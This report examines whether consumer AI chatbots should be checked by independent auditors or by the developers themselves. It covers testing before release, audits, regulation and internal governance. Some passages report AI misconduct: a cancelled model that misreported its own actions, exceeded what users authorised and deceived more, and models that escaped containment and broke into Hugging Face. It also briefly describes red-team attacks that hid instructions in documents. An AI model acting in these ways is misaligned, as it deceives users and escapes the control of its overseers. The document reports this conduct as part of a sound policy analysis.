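# Who should check consumer AI chatbots: independent oversight and self-regulation by a few developers

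## What consumer chatbots are and how their safety is checked

A consumer chatbot is a conversational AI product that a company offers to the general public, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok. People type or speak to it in ordinary language about homework, code, symptoms and breakups, and some just want company. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text which words are likely to come next. Even the developers do not know in advance how it will respond to a given message, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature. Finding out how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager therefore requires testing it many times and reading its answers. Companies currently do most of this testing on their own products, and whether they should is disputed.

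Few companies make the popular chatbots. JCOTS names ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Claude (Anthropic), Copilot (Microsoft), Perplexity (from the company of that name) and Grok (SpaceXAI), and adds that Meta, Snapchat and TikTok have their own. ChatGPT and Gemini have far more users than the rest. OpenAI announced on September 29, 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from just over 900 million in February, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), a Russian news agency report. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app has more than 1 billion monthly users. These are the companies' own counts, and they can't be compared directly because a monthly figure includes people who open the app only once. Google's figure also leaves out AI Mode, the chatbot-like feature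 in Google Search, which has another billion monthly users according to Free Press Journal's *Gemini Is Our Fastest-Growing Product Ever*. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI claimed that people spent four times as long in ChatGPT as in all other AI apps combined, though Gemini has grown a good deal since.

About half of American adults use chatbots, and 25% use them almost daily, according to a Pew survey that JCOTS cites. In an earlier Pew survey, 64% of American teenagers used them. About 14% of American adults, or more than 30 million people, use chatbots for companionship or emotional support. In a survey by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, around a third of respondents had done so in the past year.

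Some chatbots are made for companionship, and Character.AI and Replika are the usual examples. JCOTS defines companion chatbots by how they are designed and marketed, while California law defines them by whether they can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations. The choice of definition matters because people also confide in ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant. JCOTS concluded that the line between companion and general chatbots isn't meaningful for policy purposes, since the risks come from the same technology and design features.

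### The model and the product

A chatbot product consists of a model, which is the trained network, and the layers that a company adds around it. One layer is the system prompt, instructions that the company puts before every conversation and that users normally don't see. Filters, often smaller AI models, check the messages going in and out and block some of them. Memory carries facts from earlier chats into new ones. Age settings apply stricter rules when the company knows or guesses that the user is under 18.

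A developer can turn one model into several products. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic offers Fable to the public with safeguards that block certain work in biology and hacking, and relaxes some of those safeguards in Mythos, which is available to vetted organisations.

A company can also fix the product without changing the model. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that a new model was worse in some respects than its predecessor at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. It said that updates to the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chatbot, had "largely dealt with" the problem, and that it was working on the training for future releases. Another company using the same model in its own app would not have received the fix automatically, because the prompt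 is part of claude.ai.

Developers often deliberately test the bare model. Anthropic has run its suicide and self-harm evaluations without the system prompt to see the model's own tendencies more clearly. OpenAI does much the same with its main safety benchmarks. Scores from such tests may well understate how safe the product is. The tests also can't detect a failing filter or show how a conversation changes once the chatbot has stored three months of memory.

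The company that trains the model is the developer, and the company that offers the chatbot to users is the operator. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT. Snap was only the operator when it launched My AI, a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, in 2023. The few developers that train the most capable models are called frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. It proposes auditing developers, because they control the model's basic behaviour, and excludes the many firms that only deploy another company's model.

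### What happens around a release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, two days after Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The two releases are fairly typical of current practice at the larger developers.

Developers start checking a model during training with evaluations, which test what a model or product does or can be made to do. Anthropic tests snapshots of the model from various points in training, as well as a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards. It ran most of the evaluations in-house. OpenAI's tests most relevant to ordinary users start from real conversations in which earlier models did badly. Others simulate a long exchange with a distressed user who reacts to each answer, and graders check every reply against OpenAI's policy. OpenAI also runs separate tests for under-18s in six categories, including self-harm, eating disorders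 and emotional reliance. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports better scores for Astra than for its predecessor in all six.

Outsiders can learn only a limited amount from those scores. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so it warns readers not to treat the error rates as typical of everyday use. It also warns against comparing most scores across reports, because the graders, policies and test sets keep changing. OpenAI's staff can read the conversations in which the model failed, but the public sees only a score for each category.

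The next step is red teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour. A prompt that gets a model past its refusals is called a jailbreak. Anthropic pays crowd workers, recruited through data-work platforms, to do some of this testing. OpenAI uses an automated attacker that it built, as well as outside testers. One of these testers, the security firm Gray Swan, tried 1,810 attacks in which a document or web page contains hidden instructions meant to hijack the model. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the previous model.

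Governments test some models too. Brundage and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have found problems before release that developers then fixed. This is decent evidence that outside testing can catch problems a developer missed. But outsiders who need non-public access get it by contract, and Brundage and colleagues observe that the developer can then heavily influence the timing and scope of the testing and what anyone publishes.

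The developer decides whether to release a chatbot. Anthropic says that outside evaluators' input feeds into its launch decisions, but it doesn't give them a veto. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026, because of results from its own tests. The model was more persistent than its predecessor but less reliable at telling users what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond what they had authorised, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that OpenAI measured more deception than in the earlier model. The cancellation is a point in favour of internal checks, but OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, and outsiders know about the failed tests mainly because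 it chose to explain them to the press.

A developer can release a model in stages. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations and then, within days, to paying ChatGPT users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026).

When developers release a model, they publish a safety report called a system card. Anthropic's runs to more than 200 pages. Anyone can read a system card, but the developer writes it and chooses what to emphasize. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, object that Anthropic's June card disclosed safety declines, including one on self-harm, quietly and beneath a reassuring headline. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents. Their complaint is about presentation, since Anthropic did disclose the self-harm decline near the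 front of the card, shortly after stating that the models performed much like earlier ones. Developers also correct their cards. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark within three weeks of publication because it had misconfigured the original test.

After launch, the company monitors live use, and only it has access to all the conversations. Particle News reports OpenAI's estimate that more than a million people a week discuss suicide with ChatGPT. An outside tester could not have produced that number by sending prompts. Outsiders also can't easily check it, because OpenAI designed the detection benchmarks and hasn't fully disclosed its methods.

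Monitoring leads developers to fix the model or the product around it. In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health clinicians. It also began routing sensitive conversations to safer models and widened access to crisis hotlines. Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%* uses the company's most favorable figure in its title. The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found a smaller drop in undesired ones, roughly 39 to 52% according to Particle News. OpenAI conceded that safeguards could still weaken over long sessions. Users get fixes like these automatically and mostly rely on the company to tell them whether the fixes worked.

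### Evaluations, audits and regulation

People who work on product safety sort checks by who carries them out. In a first-party check, the firm examines its own product. In a second-party check, a customer examines a supplier, as when an operator tests a model before building an app on it. A third party does not make, sell or buy the product. The government institutes are third parties, and so is METR, a non-profit that tested Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up AI research. Anthropic's crowd workers are not third parties, even though they are not employees, because they test on Anthropic's behalf. People disagree about whether a third party may take money from the firm it checks.

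An audit checks a firm's systems, practices or claims against a stated standard and ends in a finding, so it involves more than an evaluation by an outsider. To test whether a chatbot encourages eating disorders in teenagers, an evaluator might send it a few thousand messages from simulated 15-year-olds and count the bad answers. An auditor would also ask whether the company ran the tests it described, whether the version it tested is the one teenagers use, and what managers did with the bad results. Answering those questions takes records and interviews, so black-box access, the ability to send prompts and read answers without seeing the logs or the company's files, is not enough. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as requiring "deep, secure access to non-public information".

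Under regulation, a government makes rules that bind the firm and can punish it for breaking them. A regulator may order an audit or rely on one, but an auditor can also work without a regulator. Brundage and colleagues present auditing as a complement to regulation and to internal safety work, and stress that an audit needs a meaningful standard to audit against. It isn't obvious that such a standard exists yet for many of the effects chatbots have on their users.

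### Everyday harms and catastrophic risk

The term "AI safety" covers two different concerns. One is harm to the people using the product. EPIC, an American privacy group, lists self-harm and suicide, delusional thinking, emotional dependence, and medical and financial harm. It argues that companies should be held responsible for chatbots as they would be for a charger that starts a fire. JCOTS adds sexual exploitation and manipulation, a particular concern with minors. It cites more than 50 cases of psychological crisis that the New York Times documented within a year, and five wrongful death suits that OpenAI faced by November 2025, including one from the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine. It is not known how often chatbots cause such harm. JCOTS found growing evidence of a correlation but little that establishes causation across the population.

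The other worry is catastrophic risk, meaning very large harms such as mass casualties. Anthropic's main risk framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, covers such risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI has a similar framework, under which GPT-6 Astra reached the top level for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which summarizes the Astra card in seven points, reflects this emphasis. It opens with hacking and mentions users under 18 only in the last sentence of the last point.

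Outside scrutiny also tends to focus on very large harms. Anthropic ties its outside evaluators' formal role to "systemic risk areas", a term from European AI rules that covers such harms. OpenAI names no outside tester in the part of the Astra card on simulated mental health conversations.

Most proposals for AI audits were also written with catastrophic risk in mind, and they don't fully suit consumer chatbots. Experts can question the bare model in a laboratory to learn whether it could help make a weapon, but checking whether a chatbot is feeding somebody's delusion probably requires the whole product, with its memory and age settings, and long conversations with the sort of person who is vulnerable to it. Brundage and colleagues do include addiction to AI and self-harm among the risks that an auditor should cover, but their scheme would exclude a companion app that runs on another firm's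 model without significantly changing it. California's Adam's Law, with its independent child safety audits for companion chatbots, is an exception to this focus on catastrophic risk.

There are four main proposals for who should check chatbots. The first is independent outsiders with access to the company's records and the freedom to publish what they find. The second is the developers themselves, who know their systems best and have the staff and data. The third is a self-regulatory organisation, founded by the largest developers, that would set rules for its members and could punish breaches, much as FINRA does for American stockbrokers. The fourth is private bodies, known as independent verification organisations, which the government would license to check developers against set standards.

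## The case for independent oversight

Supporters of independent oversight think that somebody with no stake in a chatbot should check whether it is safe. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The company that sells the chatbot chooses the tests, defines what counts as harm and publishes the results.
2. Users can't judge the chatbot's safety for themselves.
3. Conversations are private, so most harm stays invisible from outside.
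4. Therefore someone without a stake has to look.

Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team in 2017, argues for independent oversight in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026). He compares chatbots with social media, where companies also ran their own safety research and asked the public to trust it. He considers the EU's AI Act and SB 53, a California law on frontier models, the most meaningful rules on AI testing, but says both rely mainly on self-assessment. The company picks the method, writes its own safety framework and publishes it without needing anyone else to confirm it.

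Who defines harm may matter more than who runs the tests. Suppose a distressed teenager talks until three in the morning to a chatbot that never mentions methods of suicide. A company that tests only for dangerous instructions will pass that conversation, while one that also tests for emotional reliance might fail it.

There is decent evidence that users can't judge safety for themselves. In a 2025 study that JCOTS describes, researchers simulated conversations between teenagers in crisis and 25 popular chatbots. General assistants referred the user to a specific source of help 73.3% of the time, compared with 11.1% for companion apps. A teenager choosing between two apps can't see that difference in advance. Asking the chatbot doesn't help much either, since another study found that companion chatbots routinely give false answers about their own privacy policies. Users may also prefer the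 less safe product. In 2025, as Belli recounts, OpenAI temporarily brought back a retired model after some users felt betrayed by its replacement, which flattered them less.

Only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation, whereas anyone can gather data on what a social media algorithm shows to public profiles. Researchers can ask people to donate their chat histories, but this is slow, and volunteers are probably not typical.

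A company could control all the tests and still run them honestly, so the case for independent oversight also depends on companies having a conflict of interest. Belli gives a reason to think they do. Chatbots seem to keep people engaged for as long as possible, often by suggesting a next task, and they tend to validate whatever the user says. Both behaviors may be good for business but bad for someone with a delusion. JCOTS reports an emerging scholarly consensus that design for maximum engagement is a policy concern. A conflict of interest is therefore plausible, but nobody has shown how much harm it does.

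### The social media precedent

When Belli joined Twitter, social media companies had begun to let outside researchers see internal data. American law didn't require this access, and the companies later withdrew much of it. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying how it targeted political ads. In 2023 Twitter ended free academic access to its API, which let outside software collect posts in bulk, and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to monitor Facebook and Instagram.

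Belli concludes that access must have a legal basis. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, gives researchers a right to public and private data for studying systemic risks. Belli worked on that process in 2024.

JCOTS interprets the American record similarly. Companies made voluntary commitments to protect children, but researchers and reporters repeatedly found that the resulting features didn't work as intended. Hard facts about safety came out slowly, through whistleblowers, journalism and lawsuits. One lawsuit, brought by New Mexico's attorney general, ended in a $375 million verdict against Meta for misleading the public about safety.

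This history is strong evidence that companies withdraw voluntary access when it suits them, but weaker evidence that better access would have prevented harm. According to JCOTS, the science linking social media to poor mental health remains unsettled after years of work. Researchers might have got further, though, with the companies' data.

### Who defines "safe"

Belli's preferred model is food regulation. Under EU food law, a business that puts food on the market is legally responsible for its safety and must document its procedures at every stage from production to sale. The law defines "safe", and national authorities audit businesses and sample products against that definition. Belli adds that the food, medicine and car industries have all prospered under heavier regulation than AI faces.

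EPIC starts from product safety too, with the slogan that chatbots are "products, not people". It drafted a model law with two other advocacy groups. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) say in *People-First Chatbot Bill* that they wrote it to survive constitutional challenges from industry. The bill sets liability standards for injuries, restricts companies' use of chat data for profiling and advertising, and requires safeguards against chatbots posing as qualified doctors, lawyers or financial advisers. Members of Congress introduced a federal version in July 2026 (EPIC, 2026). Fairplay, the children's advocacy group that co-drafted the model bill, says legislators in seven states have introduced it.

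A liability rule gives the company a reason to be careful but leaves it in charge of testing, and a court looks at the product only after someone has been hurt. EPIC seems to want inspection as well as liability. In testimony on a Maryland chatbot bill, it asked legislators to add testing requirements for chatbot providers.

The comparison with food inspection is weaker for harms that are hard to measure. Food inspectors can compare the bacteria count in a sample with a legal limit. No equivalent limit exists for flattery or emotional dependence, and a chatbot's answer depends on who is asking and what was said before. The comparison works better for failures that a legislature could define clearly, such as giving a suicidal user no crisis referral.

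### A layer outside companies and governments

In the Just Security essay *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board argues that companies drop their own rules when these become inconvenient. The main example is Anthropic, which in February 2026 removed a pledge not to train or deploy models until it had adequate safeguards. The essay also argues that governments overreach. Gabon, for example, suspended Facebook and TikTok, citing false information and cyberbullying among its reasons. The essay therefore proposes a public-interest layer of oversight boards, watchdog groups, academic labs and user councils, all independent of companies and governments.

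The essay uses the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, as its example. The Board's rulings on individual cases bind Meta. For instance, Meta restored an anti-scam video from Taiwanese authorities after the Board overruled its removal. But the Board's broader recommendations aren't binding, Meta chose many of the first members, and Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds the Board. The essay says this hasn't compromised the Board's independence, but it was written by a Board member, who is judging their own institution.

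The Board is a limited precedent for chatbots. Someone whose post is removed knows about it and can complain, but someone whose delusion a chatbot is feeding may not realize anything is wrong. The essay concedes that a body responding only to individual cases after harm has occurred is too slow for AI. It calls for one with a mandate and resources to anticipate risks, which would make it considerably more powerful than the one Meta founded.

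### What the public wants

Independent testing is very popular in the United States. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of adults in a June poll supported requiring third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment. The published answers include no "not sure" option, which probably inflates the figure. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports 71% support for mandatory safety testing before release, with 13% opposed. Likely voters preferred required government review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, though only half of those under 35 did. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording.

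Californians gave similar answers a year earlier. The *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) found that 77% wanted government to require safety tests of the most advanced systems and a detailed plan for preventing harm.

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey in which 72% chose independent experts to do the testing, 48% the government and 37% each company. Polls also show distrust of both AI companies and government. A Quinnipiac poll found that 74% don't trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), and in May CBS News (2026) found that two-thirds doubt government policy will ensure appropriate use of AI. These findings fit the proposal for a layer independent of both. Still, when the two disagree over safety,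 Verasight's respondents would give the final say to government over companies by 49% to 16%.

These polls are good evidence of political support for oversight, but not of how it should be designed. Most of the questions concern the most powerful models or AI in general, and the AI Policy Institute described its mandatory standards to respondents in terms of bioweapons and loss of human control, so the results don't establish whether people want an auditor to inspect a companion app. Many people also have no settled view. In Verasight's poll, 56% of respondents didn't feel familiar enough with the situation to say whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety.

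### Where supporters disagree

Supporters disagree over whether checks should be voluntary or required by law. In September 2026 technology executives made a deal with President Trump that includes third-party safety assessments, in place of new federal rules. The Just Security essay recommends that companies themselves set up outside bodies and give them binding power. Belli wants legal duties, as do Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), who argue in *The Law of Evaluation* that evaluation should have a basis in law and be continuous rather than episodic. The social media record favours compulsion, and a company that sets up an oversight body voluntarily can presumably stop paying for it.

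The EU's platform law gives access to researchers, while Brundage and colleagues want professional auditors. Academics can choose their own questions, including ones that no standard covers, but good studies take years, and a chatbot may change several times before one appears. Auditors can work to a deadline and reach a finding about a particular product, but they need a standard, and much of what they see will be confidential. People who support independent audits may want quite different things. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) warns that people use "auditing", "red-teaming" and "evaluation" interchangeably and that the words risk losing their meaning.

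Whoever checks chatbots might have to read private conversations. Klaus and colleagues found that 63% of Californians are uncomfortable with technology companies using their personal information, and 76% are uncomfortable with government using it. Inspectors who read chat logs would need strict limits, particularly if they work for the state.

The remaining disagreement is over whom to protect. Many state laws have special provisions for minors, partly for tactical reasons. A White House executive order discourages states from passing onerous AI laws but exempts child safety. JCOTS thinks there is a developmental case for extra safeguards for minors, but it recommends reducing extreme harms for all users, because adults have also suffered them. EPIC agrees, and Fairplay backed a bill that covers everyone. A check limited to children would miss many of the cases documented so far.

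### The risk of minimum compliance

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, supports evaluation but sees a danger in requiring it. In guidelines for policymakers, Matt O'Shaughnessy and colleagues at the Center concluded that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment just to satisfy the law. O'Shaughnessy said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that this can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes inside a company.

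Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assemblymember behind two recent laws on AI auditors, worries about the opposite case. A company left to itself may run tests for show, to reassure the public, with no real determination to find problems. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. (She also worries that evaluators who depend on the companies for contracts will hold back.)

Bauer-Kahan and O'Shaughnessy disagree less than it seems, since both fear an assessment that finds nothing because nobody wanted it to. Their disagreement turns mainly on what a company would do without a legal duty to test. A developer that already tests seriously might move staff from open-ended investigation to paperwork, in which case O'Shaughnessy's objection holds. But a companion app with no policy on self-harm would be doing more than before even if it met only the legal minimum. In a 2025 study described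 by JCOTS, more than half of the companion apps had no explicit policy of that kind. Bauer-Kahan therefore seems to have the stronger argument for consumer chatbots, although neither offers data comparing required tests with voluntary ones.

A lot depends on how the legislature writes the duty. According to JCOTS, critics of California's first companion chatbot law, and of the state laws modelled on it, object to long lists of exemptions and to vague terms such as "reasonable efforts", which no technical agency has the job of clarifying. A company could satisfy such a law with little effort. The Center's guidelines suggest a more demanding audit that involves experts in fields from mental health to cybersecurity and also examines the incentives inside the company. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants evaluators to share their results so that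 others can judge the quality of the work, which would make a perfunctory audit easier to spot.

### What regulators and courts can already do

One could also object that outside checkers add little where the state can already act, and EPIC's own work could be cited in support. In a 2025 guide written with three former federal officials, EPIC said regulators can already protect minors under children's privacy law and the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, without waiting for new chatbot laws.

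Regulators and courts can compel companies to answer questions and can penalize them, which evaluators who work at a company's invitation cannot do. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered companies including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet to explain what they had done to evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, alleging that its promotion of ChatGPT leads people to believe the chatbot has clinical expertise.

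But these powers are mostly used after harm has become visible, which takes longer when conversations are private. JCOTS also describes attorneys general as under-resourced and spread thin. To prove that a company deceived people about safety, a state lawyer needs evidence of how the chatbot actually behaves. Independent testing could supply that evidence before a family has to sue.

The objection is stronger when no regulator, court or customer acts on a checker's critical report, because the company can then ignore it. The objection is also relevant to Belli's food comparison, in which the inspectors work for public authorities. A regulator with enough technical staff and the power to demand records could do much of this checking itself. Virginia has no such agency, according to JCOTS, which is still discussing with the state's executive branch who could oversee a chatbot law.

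## The case for keeping safety governance inside firms

Some people would leave most of the checking to the companies. Some of them see outside audits as a costly distraction from safety work that companies already do. Others take the more careful view that companies need pushing, and would legally require each one to write a safety plan and follow it. Both groups can draw on the same arguments. They can say that insiders have the expertise and the computers, see more, can act faster, and can build safety into the design. They can also say that keeping the checks inside companies means fewer people see trade secrets and private conversations.

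### What insiders can do that outsiders can't

Testing a frontier model takes a lot of computing power and people who understand the model, and a handful of companies have most of both. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), while the leading developers employ thousands. Older industries had a similar gap. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) describes an Australian drug factory whose American parent company sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. Part of this gap is a difference in funding, though, and METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

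Insiders also see the training runs, the logs and the near misses, such as a model that behaved badly in a test and never reached the public. A drug company executive told Braithwaite that staff had instructions to answer government inspectors' questions but volunteer nothing, while the company's own compliance team could ask anyone anything. Internal checkers can also set traps. One quality manager suspected that laboratory staff who got a weak result for a drug would assume it was a mistake and record the drug as full strength, so the manager secretly added weak samples to the tests. Government inspectors had no legal power to do that. A chatbot company could similarly plant made-up conversations with a suicidal user among those its reviewers check.

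This is a good argument for giving checkers deep access, but it doesn't show that they have to be employees. In August 2026 OpenAI brought in two METR staff and a contractor to examine how its models had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They could do that work once they had access, but they got access only because OpenAI invited them.

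Speed matters because so many people use the same product. If an update makes ChatGPT worse at handling suicidal users, the company needs to fix it within hours, and waiting for an outside body to approve the fix could be dangerous. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, report that officials in the two largest US meat inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the safety plans in their areas. The risk of such delays is a strong reason not to require approval for every fix, but a weak reason to avoid audits, because auditors can review fixes after the company has made them.

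The argument about design is probably the best of the five. American meat inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, but this "poke and sniff" method can't detect bacteria. Regulators eventually required companies to control contamination at each stage of production. Inspecting finished chatbots has the same problem. Whether a chatbot fosters emotional dependence depends on what the developer rewards in training, what the memory stores and whether the chatbot keeps suggesting another topic. Staff make those choices months before release. An inspector who arrives afterwards can report that the product encourages too much dependence, but by then the company has built a business around it.

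Finally, each additional person with access to a developer's systems increases the risk that the model's weights, a working jailbreak or a user's private conversations will leak. That is a reason to limit what outside checkers can copy and keep, but it seems a weak reason to exclude them, since auditors already work in banks and hospitals under confidentiality rules.

### The Chamber coalition's letter

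In April 2026, the California Chamber of Commerce and four other groups wrote to state senators to oppose a bill on children's use of companion chatbots unless the legislature amended it. In the letter, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), they wrote that third-party audits "generally do not advance safety objectives" and place a significant burden on the companies that must commission them.

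The coalition argues that no clear standard exists for psychological harm. The bill covered "severe" emotional harm to a "reasonable child", and the coalition pointed out that children differ widely in age, resilience and support at home. Researchers who have spent their careers studying how technology affects people haven't reached clear conclusions, so the coalition doubts that an auditing firm could. It also argues that qualified auditors are scarce, and says companies subject to European audit rules have spent millions of dollars on outside fees and face a new audit as soon as the last one ends.

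Companies normally keep their internal risk assessments confidential. The coalition also worries that if the law made them publish detailed ones, staff might write less frankly, knowing that a plaintiff's lawyer would read the assessments.

The letter is a lobbying document, and its overall position is milder than its most quotable line. The coalition welcomed the bill's general approach, including impact assessments and parental controls, and asked the legislature to define the role of audits instead of leaving that to the attorney general.

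The argument about standards is weaker than the coalition thinks. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it described, or whether its reviewers follow its own self-harm policy, without settling what chatbots do to teenagers. And if "severe" emotional harm is too vague for an auditor to apply, it is also too vague for the company's staff. The shortage of auditors may ease as demand grows. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, went from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026, according to CNBC. The coalition offers evidence that audits are expensive, but none that they fail to improve safety.

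The point about candour is stronger. Coglianese and Lazer describe the same problem with environmental audits, which a regulator could use against the companies that wrote them. The government responded by assuring companies that it generally wouldn't use audits this way. Legislators could offer chatbot companies similar protection for honest internal assessments, but if it extended to private lawsuits, families who sue would lose some of their best evidence.

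### When the law makes firms write the rules

The more careful version of this position has support in Braithwaite's theory of enforced self-regulation. Under his proposal, the government compels each company to write rules that suit its circumstances. A regulator approves the rules or sends them back if they are too weak, and citizens' groups can comment. The company then sets up and pays for an independent inspection group, while government inspectors mainly check that this group is independent and tough. A company that breaks its approved rules breaks the law. If managers overrule the head of compliance, that person must tell the regulator, and failing to do so is a crime.

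Braithwaite wanted this legal backing because companies may be more capable than government of regulating their conduct, but are "not necessarily more willing". A voluntary programme will stop violations that cost the company money and many that cost nothing to fix, but managers will often ignore recommendations that go much further. A chatbot company therefore has reason to fix answers that embarrass it in the press, but less reason to change a companion chatbot that keeps lonely people talking and paying.

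Coglianese and Lazer studied a broader family of rules, which they call management-based regulation. These rules require companies to analyse their own risks and write a plan for controlling them, whereas regulators usually tell companies what equipment or methods to use or set a result they must achieve. Coglianese and Lazer think this approach makes most sense when government can't easily measure the results and companies differ a lot or their technology keeps changing. Consumer chatbots fit that description well, since emotional dependence is hard to measure and a safeguard that suits one model may be useless for the next.

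Food safety is the main example. A meat company has to map its production process, identify the hazards and choose the points where it can control them. It sets a limit at each point, decides what to do when something exceeds the limit, and keeps records that inspectors can read. A chatbot company could treat the moment when a user mentions suicide as one such point. It might limit the share of replies that lack a crisis referral, and plan to route those conversations to a safer model if the share exceeds the limit.

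Belli's comparison with food regulation supports both independent oversight and governance inside firms, because government inspects the food while the company writes its own safety plan.

The results look fairly encouraging, though Coglianese and Lazer caution that they are before-and-after comparisons that don't control for other causes. After the US meat rules took effect, the prevalence of Salmonella fell by about 10 to 60%, depending on the product. Illness from seven major foodborne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Damage claims in the chemical industry, which has similar rules, fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, although the main worker safety rule dates only from 1992. Massachusetts credited its planning law with part of a large fall in toxic emissions, but many neighbouring states without such a law also did better than average.

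Compliance was much less impressive. When the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth, it found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the company's hazard analysis was incomplete. Companies also have a reason to leave out hazards that an inspector is unlikely to spot, particularly ones that are expensive to fix. This is a problem for the theory, because the reason for letting companies write their own plans is that insiders can see hazards that outsiders can't.

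Coglianese and Lazer conclude that such rules usually still need government enforcement, since companies may otherwise comply only superficially. They suggest that more frequent inspections, independent auditors, or committees with union or community members may be critical to success. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash judge that the results of management-based strategies are unlikely to be reliable enough for these strategies to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

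California's SB 53 already works partly this way, since developers write their own safety frameworks. But the law requires them only to publish those frameworks, not to have a regulator approve them first, as Braithwaite proposed.

### How a firm checks itself

Many large companies, especially banks, organise their internal checks using the Three Lines Model. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that AI developers should adopt it. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to remember users' moods between conversations. The team building the feature is responsible for the risk, so it has to work out whether the memory could feed a delusion and change the design if so. A separate safety team offers expertise, monitors the work and challenges the builders' conclusions.

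Internal audit, in the technical sense, is a team independent of senior management that reports to the board of directors on whether the company's risk management works. It would check whether the safety team chose the right tests, whether somebody explained away a bad result, and whether the company is following its published safety framework in substance or only in form. To find out, auditors can attend meetings, interview staff and read documents, but they wouldn't normally retest the mood feature from scratch. The head of internal audit then tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of how large a risk is.

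Schuett found no public sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit team, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. Developers may have added some of these since then. Still, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) was written for companies that had yet to set one up, and it covers basic questions such as what the auditors should examine and how much technical information they need.

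The board matters because it can replace the chief executive. But outside directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because members felt he had withheld important information. He soon returned, and several directors left. Schuett does not claim that internal audit would have changed the outcome, since many details aren't public.

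OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee of its board in 2024. Later that year, it said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, which gives the committee real power on paper. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a less direct role. It can elect and remove some of the company's directors, so it could replace directors who ignored a danger, but only if its trustees found out in time.

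Staff who spot a problem may need a way to report it without going through their managers. Schuett suggests that internal audit could receive these reports because it is independent of management but inside the company, so sensitive information doesn't have to leave. Connecticut has a law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection at frontier developers, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam.

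These channels work only if employees trust them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reports. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, that fear would weaken its internal checks.

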